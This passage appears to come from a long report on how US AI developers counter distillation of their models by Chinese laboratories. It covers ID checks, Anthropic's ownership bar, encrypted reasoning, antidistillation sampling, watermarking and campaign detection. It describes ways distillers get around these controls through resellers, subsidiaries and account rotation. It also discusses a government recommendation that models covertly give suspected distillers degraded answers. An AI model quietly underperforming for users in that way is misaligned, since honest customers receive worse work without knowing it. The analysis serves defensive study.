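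The check therefore pushes a copier from many small accounts towards a few large ones, which helps OpenAI somewhat. Divided among 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges come to about 670 each, which looks like ordinary use. If they all came from a single account, staff could examine them together and OpenAI could cut the customer off with one ban.

### Objections and replies

Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that OpenAI's identity check was a "baby step" and that anyone who thought it was enough had "a false sense of security". She said criminals routinely take over verified accounts. She also pointed out that OpenAI was verifying organisations, not the individual users within them. She wanted companies to look for abnormal access and monitor all model inputs and outputs, including for violations of intellectual property.

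The fullest objection from a developer is a forum post, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*. The post assumes that OpenAI introduced the check to stop distillation and argues that it cannot work, because a determined copier could pay other people to verify or use stolen accounts. Honest customers must give a face scan to Persona, which may keep the scan data for up to three years, and OpenAI can retrieve their ID documents from Persona. The post adds that the check clearly had not slowed DeepSeek down, but this is weak evidence against the check because the extraction that Microsoft reportedly noticed took place in autumn 2024, months before the check existed.

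Another participant, who was not a lawyer, thought the check might breach the EU's data protection law, which requires freely given consent for processing biometric data. The participant argued that consent is hardly free if a customer has no other way to access the model, and doubted that any of the law's other exceptions would apply.

Failed verifications were the most common complaint. Customers described links that expired and would not renew, and one tried ten times without success. A developer in Poland had an identity card and driving licence only on a phone, and Persona would not accept them. Another verified a personal account, then could not use the same ID for a more important business account for 90 days. OpenAI's staff replied that reused IDs were one of the two main causes of recent failures. The limit that makes mass registration harder also blocked people with two legitimate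 accounts. It is unknown how often verification failed, since people whose verification went smoothly had little reason to post.

Sean McHale, a partner at the consultancy West Monroe, defended the check by comparing it to the "know your customer" rules that cryptocurrency businesses follow to prevent money laundering. He saw it as a simple form of regulation that needs no new system of records. The comparison is also relevant to Litan's criticism, because financial firms do not rely on a passport check alone but also monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. Verified identities make this monitoring more useful, because a firm that finds something wrong knows whom to exclude. One forum user suspected that OpenAI's real purpose was to be able to ban a person for life, not just close their account.

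The argument is persuasive if OpenAI both checks identities and monitors use, and Brockman's description suggests that it does. The check alone would do little to stop a company with one account that had passed it, and if OpenAI relied only on monitoring, a copier could replace each closed account by signing up with a new email address. OpenAI has not published how many suspicious customers the check turned away, so its effect on distillation is unknown.

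### Anthropic's check

Several developers in the forum threads said they would avoid the ID check by using Anthropic's or Google's models instead. Anthropic has since introduced its own check. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that verification is rolling out "for a few use cases" and that users may be asked to verify when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine integrity checks. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic does not specify the use cases. Anthropic also uses Persona and asks for a physical ID and possibly a live selfie. Users can appeal to Anthropic's staff after a failed attempt. Anthropic says that Persona, not Anthropic, stores the images.

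Anthropic says it checks identity to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and meet legal obligations. Like OpenAI, it does not mention distillation when explaining the check. It also states no limit on how many accounts one person may verify, so the calculation involving 24,000 IDs does not apply to Claude.

In an earlier version of its verification page, Anthropic asked only individuals to verify their identity and listed opening an account from an unsupported location among its grounds for a ban. The later version adds organisations, which must give a legal name, an address and a registration number. Those details establish that a company exists and where it is registered. A separate rule, which Anthropic adopted in September 2025, covers who controls the company.

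## Anthropic's bar on Chinese-controlled companies

On 4 September 2025, Anthropic announced that it would stop serving companies under Chinese control, wherever they operated. Its terms already prohibited the use of Claude from inside China, but Chinese groups had kept using it through subsidiaries that were registered in other countries and looked like ordinary foreign customers.

### The ownership test

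Anthropic's bar, set out in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), covers organisations "whose ownership structures subject them to control" from places where Anthropic does not offer its products. This includes any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places.

Suppose that a company headquartered in Shenzhen owns 80% of a Dutch holding company, which in turn owns 70% of a software firm in Singapore. Anthropic supports both the Netherlands and Singapore, and the Singapore firm's own list of shareholders shows no Chinese company. The Shenzhen company's indirect share is

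$$0.80 \times 0.70 = 0.56,$$

or 56%, so the firm may not use Claude. A block on Chinese internet traffic would have let it through.

If both holdings were 60%, multiplying them would give the Shenzhen company an indirect stake of only 36% in the Singapore firm. The Shenzhen company could still outvote the Dutch company's other shareholders, and the Dutch company could outvote the Singapore firm's other shareholders. Anthropic's announcement gives no method for calculating indirect ownership, but the Singapore firm would probably fail the control test anyway.

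A Singapore company owned 49% by the Shenzhen company and 51% by two local founders is just under the threshold, and it can use Claude if the founders really run the business. If the Shenzhen company has the right to appoint most of the directors, Anthropic could still exclude the business for being under Chinese control. The announcement does not define control any further, so a company at 49% cannot be certain whether it is barred. A Singapore company owned entirely by one Chinese citizen cannot be certain either, because the 50% test counts only shares held by companies.

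Most news reports named four countries, as in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, but the rule covers every place that Anthropic doesn't support. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* also omitted Hong Kong, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Syria, Venezuela, Ethiopia, Libya and Nicaragua. Read literally, the rule bars the Kenyan subsidiary of an Ethiopian bank. This breadth may well be a side effect of reusing an existing list of countries, since Anthropic's reasons for the rule concern authoritarian adversaries of the United States.

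### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic first argued that companies controlled by authoritarian states such as China can be legally compelled to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they would find such demands hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff want. This argument does not require evidence that a particular customer has done something wrong.

Anthropic also argued that a subsidiary abroad could use Claude to build applications that eventually serve a hostile state's military or intelligence services. An Anthropic executive gave the *Financial Times* the same reason, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

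Distillation was a minor part of Anthropic's public case for the bar in September 2025, coming last and taking up part of one sentence. Anthropic wrote that Chinese-controlled companies "could also potentially" use its models to advance their own AI development through techniques like distillation, and to compete with American and allied companies. It gave no examples or figures. Five months later, it published detailed accusations against three Chinese laboratories.

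The competitive background may have mattered more than the statement suggests. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China, particularly after DeepSeek's success. Even so, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit any customer from using Claude to train competing models, so the company did not need an ownership rule to forbid distillation. For distillation, the rule mainly lets Anthropic refuse a subsidiary of a Chinese AI developer because of who owns it, without finding out what the subsidiary does with Claude's answers.

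### The revenue Anthropic gave up

An unnamed Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* repeats the figure, which comes from that one person. The news reports that repeat it don't give the period it covers or how Anthropic calculated it. Hughes (2025) reported in *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* that Anthropic, then valued at $183 billion, also expected to lose some of the business to rivals.

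If the figure is roughly right, Chinese-controlled companies were using Claude heavily before September 2025, and mostly for ordinary purposes. On the earlier estimates, the answers in the three campaigns that Anthropic later described would have cost between about $480,000 and $6 million. If Anthropic gave up $200 million in business, for example, that was between 33 and more than 400 times as much. Some of the lost customers may have been distilling Claude, but distillation on that scale could account for only a small part of the money.

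Nicholas Cook, an AI industry lawyer with 15 years at international law firms in China, expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest. He told AFP that American providers already faced barriers in this market and that the affected groups had been choosing Chinese models on their own. The effect may have been modest for the market as a whole, but hundreds of millions of dollars was a considerable sum even for Anthropic, which had just raised $13 billion from investors.

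### Enforcement

The commercial terms give Anthropic enough power to act once it knows who owns a customer. They require customers to comply with its supported-regions policy and to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. Anthropic normally has to give 30 days' notice to end a contract, but it can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking the policy.

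Finding out who owns a customer is harder. A request to Claude contains no information about shareholders, and company registers often show only the next owner in the chain. In the example above, Anthropic would have to trace ownership past the Dutch holding company to find the one in Shenzhen.

Cloud platforms make this more difficult because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own services. The customer may deal mainly with them, so Anthropic needs their help to identify a buyer and its owners. Anthropic (2024) had already limited the use of Claude on Google's Vertex AI to supported countries, and the 2025 rule also covers cloud customers, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

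In July 2026, ten months after the rule took effect, the *Financial Times* reported that several Chinese companies were still using Claude. Unnamed people cited in the report, which OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises, said that the payments company Ant Financial had given employees corporate Claude accounts through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, let engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions but did not provide access itself, according to five employees. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reported that other companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. These practices apparently broke Anthropic's terms but neither American nor Chinese law.

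The account of Ant, if accurate, describes the arrangement that Anthropic wrote the rule to stop. An ownership rule is harder to apply to the ByteDance case, because an engineer who buys a personal subscription has no shareholders to check. Anthropic replied that it enforces its policy through "continuous, evolving detection systems" and works with partners to identify and ban accounts. Neither summary of the report gives the number of accounts Anthropic had closed because of their ownership.

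### Country blocks and the rules of other companies

A country block is easier to automate than an ownership test. OpenAI warns that it may block or suspend accounts that use its API from an unsupported country, and it also blocks people who pay with methods from unsupported countries.

Intermediaries can pass regional restrictions on to their own customers fairly easily. Cursor, a coding tool that offers several companies' models, warned in documentation copied by Tech Dev Notes (2026) that some models might be unavailable in certain regions because of the providers' policies. But to apply Anthropic's ownership rule, Cursor would need to know who controls each business customer.

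OpenAI and Google had not adopted an ownership bar by July 2026. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both had confirmed supplying advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of companies it says have links to the Chinese military. The sales were legal, according to *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (The News International, 2026), because US export controls applied to particular entities and locations, and Singapore was not restricted.

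OpenAI and Google defended the sales differently, according to InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the *Financial Times* investigation. OpenAI said it did not offer direct access in China, but that companies with Chinese owners or managers could use its products where it could monitor compliance and detect distillation. It did not treat a company's nationality or origin as the only factor in deciding whether to restrict access. Google said its AI products were available in Hong Kong and Singapore under terms that expressly forbid distillation. It acknowledged that geographical limits alone were easy to get around and emphasised its "strong protections", as Combs (2026) reported in *Google highlights 'strong protections' amid AI sales to Chinese subsidiaries*.

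The Singapore firm in the worked example could therefore buy access from OpenAI if OpenAI was satisfied that it could monitor the firm, and from Google if the firm kept to the terms. Anthropic would refuse the firm before it sent any requests. OpenAI's approach lets the firm use the model for ordinary work, but OpenAI has to detect any distillation before the firm has collected many outputs.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that in June 2026 it had cut off API users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, and that it had informed the US government. Anthropic, which had barred Alibaba outright, made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory around the same time. Neither approach kept out all suspected copiers, and nobody has published comparable figures that would show which let more through.

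Microsoft's position is less clear. The *Financial Times* report linked Microsoft to Claude only through its Azure platform. Anthropic says it is the only frontier AI company that restricts sales to Chinese-controlled companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. If that is correct, and if Microsoft counts as a frontier AI company, Microsoft has no equivalent rule for its own models.

### Chinese and outside reactions

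The day after the announcement, Zhipu, which had also courted OpenAI's Chinese customers in 2024, offered to move Claude's API customers to its GLM-4.5 model. Customers only had to change the web address their software sent requests to, according to Telecom Live's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025). However, GLM-4.5's answers might be worse than Claude's. By October, Moonshot was also trying to win over Claude's former users, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* (2025).

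Chinese officials and state media criticised the rule as political. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said he was unfamiliar with the specifics but that China opposed "politicizing trade and sci-tech issues", according to CGTN's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry* (Liang and Hu, 2025), a column in the state-run *Science and Technology Daily*, argued that capable Chinese companies would not depend on American AI and that the ban would encourage them to develop their own, as it said chip sanctions had. It added that Anthropic was giving up experience it could gain in one of the world's largest AI markets.

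Their evidence was mixed. They cited rankings in which Chinese open models, including R1 and Qwen3, had beaten similar products from Google and Meta, which supports the claim that Chinese companies had good alternatives. The approving comments they quoted from Reddit, an American discussion site, are weak evidence of what companies would do. In their argument about the Chinese market, they also overlooked how little of it Anthropic could serve, since it had already barred customers in China. If the July 2026 report is accurate, engineers at ByteDance, which develops its own models, still wanted Claude enough to claim it on expenses.

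Cook called the rule the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major American AI company, and expected people to ask whether others should do the same. Some news reports went further. Semafor wrote that no American AI company had previously limited sales to China, but OpenAI had already blocked API traffic from the country in 2024. Liang and Hu more precisely called the rule the first restriction by a prominent American AI company on Chinese-controlled businesses overseas.

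### The loophole and the intermediary

The executive who briefed the *Financial Times* said that Anthropic was acting "to close a loophole that allows Chinese companies to access frontier AI", according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. A block based only on country would refuse a company in Hangzhou but allow its subsidiary in Singapore. The Chinese state might still compel the company to hand over data, because the parent controls the subsidiary and remains subject to Chinese law.

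One objection is that the rule falls most heavily on businesses that have no interest in copying Claude. A Portuguese hotel chain owned by a Shanghai group, for example, could no longer use Claude to answer guests' emails, and it would probably comply because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect. A laboratory determined to collect Claude's answers can go through a proxy reseller. KrASIA reported that users continued to reach Claude through such resellers after the ban, and analysts there expected the rule to have little effect on AI development in mainland China. The revenue estimate above also suggests that Anthropic turned away far more ordinary business than distillation.

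Anthropic could reply that the hotel chain's owner is subject to the same laws as the owner of an AI developer, and that another part of the group could gain access through a harmless subsidiary's account. That is possible, but the risk is much greater at a technology group with its own AI laboratory. Anthropic could have barred only those groups, but it would then have had to investigate what each customer's parent company does. It chose a test based on shareholdings, which is simpler to apply but harsher on companies like the hotel chain.

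Anthropic's rule makes large-scale copying harder, even though Chinese laboratories can use intermediaries to get around it. Without the rule, a Chinese laboratory could open a corporate account through a Singapore subsidiary, pay normal prices and send millions of requests under its own name. With it, the laboratory has to use resellers or false accounts, which may be unreliable and which Anthropic can close when it finds them. The Decoder expected the rule to matter in China only once American developers could do much larger training runs than Chinese hardware allowed, since Chinese companies could otherwise rely on their own models. If that gap opens, Claude will be more valuable to Chinese laboratories, and they will have more reason to look for intermediaries.

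## Hiding a model's reasoning and altering its answers

Identity checks and ownership rules limit who can use a model. Distillers who get in anyway, through a reseller or a front company, still need useful training data, so US developers have also changed what their models output. They show summaries instead of reasoning traces, and Anthropic now controls where the hidden reasoning can go. Researchers have proposed ways to make visible text less useful as training data, and US agencies have recommended giving suspected distillers worse answers.

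### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

In October 2026 Anthropic called transcripts of Claude's reasoning "the most valuable kind of data" for distillers, as quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The training loss $L$ has one term for each token the teacher wrote. DeepSeek's problem about the integer $n$ therefore gives a student one or two corrections if it trains only on the answer, and thousands if it also trains on the trace.

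A model also reveals reasoning when it grades other work. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, describes distillers who ask a strong model to explain the grades it gives. The explanations show what the model treats as good work, how it finds errors and how it weighs them against each other. Hiding the reasoning trace doesn't help here, because the explanation is part of the answer.

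### The move to summaries

In 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, with the reasoning hidden. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning traces, which let Muennighoff and colleagues collect 59,000 of them for s1. Google and Anthropic both switched to summaries in 2025. Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks Google probably changed course so quickly because it feared distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 GPT, Claude and Gemini models all returned summaries through their APIs, with Claude's the shortest and GPT-5 mini's the longest.

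A summary of the trace in DeepSeek's example might give the decisive steps, in which the model reduced the sum to $\sqrt{n^4 + 289}$, factored 289 and found $n = 12$. It would leave out the wrong turns, the remark that the result looked too simple, and the rechecking.

Hiding the full trace can make it harder for customers to find a model's mistakes. If a model gets a tax calculation wrong, the full trace may show the mistaken assumption, while a summary may omit it. Researchers are affected more, because they can no longer repeat the s1 experiment in the same way on a current Gemini model. They can still study the traces of open-weight models such as R1, so hiding American traces has made a Chinese model more useful to them. Summaries can also keep passwords and access keys that a model has memorised from reaching users, a benefit unrelated to distillation.

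### Where Claude's hidden reasoning may go

Anthropic still sends customers Claude's full reasoning, encrypted in "thinking blocks" that they can store and send back but can't read. The API handles each request separately, so a customer's software has to send back the whole conversation every time, including Claude's earlier reasoning.

Distillers and researchers found ways to recover some of the hidden reasoning despite the encryption. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic described controls on how this reasoning can be moved, which its developer help page *Preserved thinking* explains in detail. The API now checks that each thinking block comes back with the same instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, and rejects the request if they don't match. On some models, it also checks which account created the block.

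| Claude model | Accounts subject to the matching check | Accounts that can reuse a thinking block |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 | Those opened since 31 August 2026 | No account limit listed |
| Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | Those opened since 31 August 2026 | The account that created it and linked accounts |
| Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | All | The account that created it and linked accounts |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation there. It also stops older models with weaker protections from reading the reasoning of newer ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. The account limit is aimed at distillers who move their transcripts to a new account after a ban. If a transcript leaks, the limit also protects ordinary customers, whose private information may be in the reasoning. It does little against a front company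 that does all its work through one account and keeps it open.

Developers of long-running agents had the most to change. When an agent's conversation grows too long to send, their software typically replaces the first part with a short summary. Under the new check, later thinking blocks then no longer match the conversation before them, and the next request fails. Anthropic thinks this shortening is the most common reason developers need to make changes, and it offers its own version, which keeps the most recent turns word for word. Software that adds reminders or changes the agent's tools partway through a conversation may also need rewriting.

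A developer who hasn't done the rewriting can have the API discard the mismatched blocks. Claude then answers without its earlier reasoning, and the API reports which blocks it dropped. Anthropic recommends this only as a stopgap, because it can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes, which customers pay for. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't need to do anything.

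Anthropic estimates that these controls, together with new classifiers, have cut the reasoning that distillers extract by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

### How much a summary still teaches

These measures protect the full trace, but they would matter less if a distiller could get most of the benefit from the summary, which customers receive in plain text. Javaheri and colleagues, at Oxford and other institutions, tested whether a distiller could. They argued that earlier tests of defences, including one of Anthropic's, had measured the student model too soon, right after it trained on the teacher's text, because a serious laboratory would go on to reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1.

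They first trained several models on the same questions by distillation, by reinforcement learning and by both in turn. Reinforcement learning beat distillation in almost every case, and the combination beat either alone. They explain this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ tries. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

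Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in a thousand tries. If it gets sixteen attempts, as R1-Zero did, it has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once, and without a success reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce. If distillation raises the success rate per attempt to just 2%, that chance becomes 28%. The student would still do poorly on a math test, which would suggest that distillation had failed, but reinforcement learning would now have enough successes to improve it.

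A summary may be enough for that first small improvement. Javaheri and colleagues report that, after reinforcement learning, small models trained on commercial models' summaries and answers did about as well at mathematics as those trained on full traces. The comparison covered only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini because the researchers had no full traces from Gemini. They told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before publishing, and all three agreed to publication.

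The result is a serious problem for summaries as a defence, but the experiments were limited. Students that went through both kinds of training had at most 3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of V3's, and all the tasks were mathematics. The teachers were not the companies' strongest models. Javaheri and colleagues expect summaries to leak useful information at any size and in agent work, though they concede nobody has shown this. A strong model's trace on a task lasting hours may well contain decisions that a short summary leaves out.

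Employees of Chinese AI companies told The Information in November 2026 that distillation capturing the full reasoning of the best American models was becoming almost impossible, according to the South Korean broadcaster SBS News. Their accounts are consistent with the Oxford result, because the employees were describing the loss of the full traces, while Javaheri and colleagues were asking how much a student model needs them.

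Developers could make summaries vaguer or cut steps from answers. Javaheri and colleagues object that a mathematician and a distiller who ask for the same proof need the same steps. Removing those steps hurts both, and the mathematician can switch to a competitor.

### Antidistillation sampling

Another approach leaves the text complete but changes its wording so that a student model learns less from it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed the best-known method, which biases the teacher model's random choice of each next word towards words that would make a student worse.

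The developer doesn't know what model the distiller is training, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Consider one candidate word $v$. Training the proxy on $v$ would shift its weights $\theta$ slightly, and its loss $\ell$ on some test, such as a set of mathematics problems, would rise or fall a little. A word that makes the loss rise is a good one to slip into a trace. For a very small shift, the change in loss is proportional to

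$$\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\ \nabla_\theta \log p(v \mid c_t; \theta) \rangle,$$

where $c_t$ is the text so far. Calculating this separately for every word in the vocabulary, at every position, would be hopelessly slow.

Savani and colleagues avoid this by turning the calculation round. They compute $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ once, which gives the direction in which the proxy gets worse fastest, and save a second copy of the proxy that has moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. Then they compare the two copies:

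$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid c_t; \theta + \epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid c_t; \theta)}{\epsilon}.$$

This is almost the same quantity, and it takes only two runs of the proxy to get it for the whole vocabulary. If the damaged copy gives a word a higher probability than the sound copy does, learning that word pushes a student towards the damage. The teacher then picks its next word with probability proportional to

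$$\exp\left(\frac{\log p^{*}(v \mid c_t)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(v)\right),$$

where $p^{*}$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature (higher values make the choice more random) and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the tilt.

In the earlier example the teacher gave "therefore" a probability of 0.6, "so" 0.3 and "but" 0.1. Suppose $\tau$ is 1, and $\lambda\hat\Delta$ is 1 for "so" and 0 for the others. The weight of "so" rises to $0.3 \times e \approx 0.82$, and after rescaling the three probabilities become 0.40, 0.54 and 0.07. The teacher now writes "so" most often, and the proof is just as good. As $\lambda$ grows, the tilt can outweigh the teacher's original probabilities and produce words that make no sense.

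Savani and colleagues used a 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. They wanted distillation to leave the student less accurate than it was before. Raising the teacher's temperature did this only after the teacher's own accuracy had fallen to 20%, while antidistillation sampling did it with the teacher still scoring 70%. The proxy and the student came from different model families, so the method doesn't depend on guessing the distiller's model correctly.

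A teacher that gets 70% of its problems right is still a poor product if it could do better. The sample traces are worse than the accuracy suggests. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, its solution to a problem about saving for a wallet was readable, though it started calling the girl in the question "Stingy Betty". At 71%, when asked about a painter's sales, it repeated the word "fiber" and apologised that it was designed for something else before solving the problem correctly. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reasonably concludes that defences should be tested for fluency and usefulness as well as for the teacher's accuracy.

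Javaheri and colleagues then tested the method themselves on a half-billion-weight Qwen student, using three strengths that cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its normal level. The student did worse after training on the altered traces, as Savani and colleagues had found. But after reinforcement learning, the students at the two lower strengths almost caught up with one trained on clean traces, and they beat a model that had done reinforcement learning without distillation. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage, and it left the teacher close to useless. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a company to accept.

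Other researchers have tried to do more harm to student models with less visible changes. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewriting traces after the model has written them. The rewritten traces cut a student's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, to about 10%, close to random guessing, although a version that swapped only 30 tokens per trace had limited effect. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of the trace and keeps the rest coherent, because a distiller who notices an odd trace can throw it away. These methods are more promising than nonsense about fiber, but they would also have to withstand further reinforcement learning, which antidistillation sampling did not.

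### Watermarks

A watermark lets a developer recognise its model's text later, but doesn't make the text less useful for training a student model. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude models launched from 2 August would watermark all the text they write, and it later extended the watermark to many older models. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) attributes the change to the EU's AI Act, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and doesn't mention distillation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported the same reason.

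Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. It replaces the random number that settles each choice of word with one calculated from a secret key and the last few words. In a simplified version, the model writes "therefore" if the number is below 0.6, "so" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and "but" otherwise. Over many sentences each word still turns up as often as before. Someone with the key (and, in this simple version, the model's probabilities) can recalculate the numbers and see whether the words match them. Text from another source would match at such a point by luck with probability

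$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46.$$

Over fifty similar choices, ordinary text would match about 23 times and watermarked text all fifty. If an editor changed half of the words, there would still be about 36 matches, which would rarely happen by chance. With only five choices, the difference would be weak evidence of a watermark. The Indian Express' *Will Anthropic's new AI text watermarking method make Claude's responses worse?* reports that the watermark applies to text longer than 200 tokens. Facts and code offer fewer free choices, so they carry less of the watermark. Anthropic says that a complete rewrite removes it.

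Sources disagree on whether watermarking lowers the quality of answers. Anthropic found no effect in internal tests, and Google DeepMind found no significant difference in users' ratings when it watermarked some of Gemini's answers. Alexander Cui of GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, said in Tom's Guide's *Claude is watermarking every response* that quality does "subtly decrease", though most people wouldn't notice. Anthropic's finding is more plausible, because the watermark leaves the odds of each word unchanged, and Google DeepMind's comparison with real users is better evidence than Cui's general remark.

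The watermark could still help prove that particular answers went into a particular model, which is the weakest part of the accusations against Chinese laboratories. If investigators obtained a laboratory's training data, they could ask Anthropic to look for Claude's pattern, but developers rarely publish such data. The watermark also carries no information about the customer, so it can't show which account collected the text. And a laboratory could say, as DeepSeek did about OpenAI's answers, that it had picked the text up from the web by accident. That could explain a few watermarked pages, but not hundreds of thousands of neatly formatted questions and answers.

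### Worse answers for suspected distillers

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory on the large-scale distillation of American models by Chinese companies. It lists three immediate actions for American companies. One is to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that they gain less from what they collect. In February Anthropic had similarly announced work on safeguards to "reduce the efficacy of model outputs for illicit distillation", a phrase that could also cover summaries and the controls on thinking blocks.

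Altering answers appeals to developers because a distiller may not notice. A banned distiller knows to open another account, but one who gets slightly worse answers may keep paying for them and train on the results.

Making the final answers wrong would probably achieve little. The s1 student model improved even though almost half of its training answers were wrong. In mathematics and programming, a distiller can check answers with a program and discard the wrong ones, as DeepSeek did with its own models' answers. To be effective, the alterations would have to damage the reasoning or be made in areas such as legal writing, where no program can check the answers. The agencies say that Chinese companies run quality checks designed to detect such countermeasures.

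American companies may already be doing some of this. Chinese developers told The Information that American models answer questions that look like distillation less thoroughly or pass them to a weaker model, and that some OpenAI models get worse when one account asks too much within an hour. One researcher at a Chinese company thought GPT-6 and the Claude Fable models also left a "fingerprint" by using natural but statistically unusual words. In Claude's case, the fingerprint may be the watermark, although Anthropic says the watermark never pushes the model towards a word it wouldn't have considered. All these sources are unnamed outsiders, who can't easily tell whether a company is defending its models or saving computing power.

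Altering answers can harm honest customers without their knowledge. If a filter wrongly suspected one legitimate request in a thousand, a thousand out of every million would get a deliberately poorer answer. Customers whose requests were blocked would see an error and could complain or try elsewhere, but those given an altered answer may never find out, and some will have put it into a contract or a piece of software. The developer can't warn them without also warning the distillers. A limit based on volume would mainly affect heavy users, such as a retailer that has a model sort fifty thousand customer reviews in an hour and gets back careless work.

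## How extraction campaigns are detected and cut off

Giving a customer worse answers or closing their account helps only if the developer has correctly identified them as a distiller. A single request from a distiller usually looks like anyone else's, so developers look for patterns across many requests and accounts.

### What a campaign looks like

In its February 2026 post, Anthropic gave an approximate example of a prompt it had seen repeatedly, in which the sender asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. A consultancy might send the same prompt. Anthropic argues that the sign of a campaign is variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

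Similarities between accounts can also be a sign of extraction. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggests that one program was dividing the work among them. Nearly half of the traffic it attributes to MiniMax moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That speed is suspicious because most businesses would test a new model before moving half their work to it, while a distiller wants to start learning from the strongest model immediately.

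The US agencies that issued the September 2026 advisory on distillation added signs that developers can look for in a single account. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists nonstop use, a new subscription that immediately reaches maximum use, and sudden changes in identifying data. Subscriptions have a flat monthly price and usually serve one person, but according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese companies buy premium ones in bulk and share them among teams of developers. These signs are not proof, since a hospital's software also runs all night and a programmer may use up a new subscription on the first day.

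The number of requests per account is a poor guide on its own. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its September threat report, Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. Per account and day, that makes

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{3{,}500} \approx 860 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{300{,}000}{5{,}380 \times 10} \approx 5.6.$$

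A cap of 100 requests a day would have severely limited Alibaba's accounts but would not have affected a typical Moonshot account. Someone using Claude to tidy up emails could easily send more than six requests a day.

### Proxy resellers

Laboratories generally send distillation traffic through proxy resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", which hide where it came from. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, notes in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that finding a reseller doesn't prove that all its customers are distilling, since many may only want help with code.

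Resellers make campaigns harder to detect and stop. One network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. Resellers also make it harder to tell who is responsible, since some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's requests in 2026 also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

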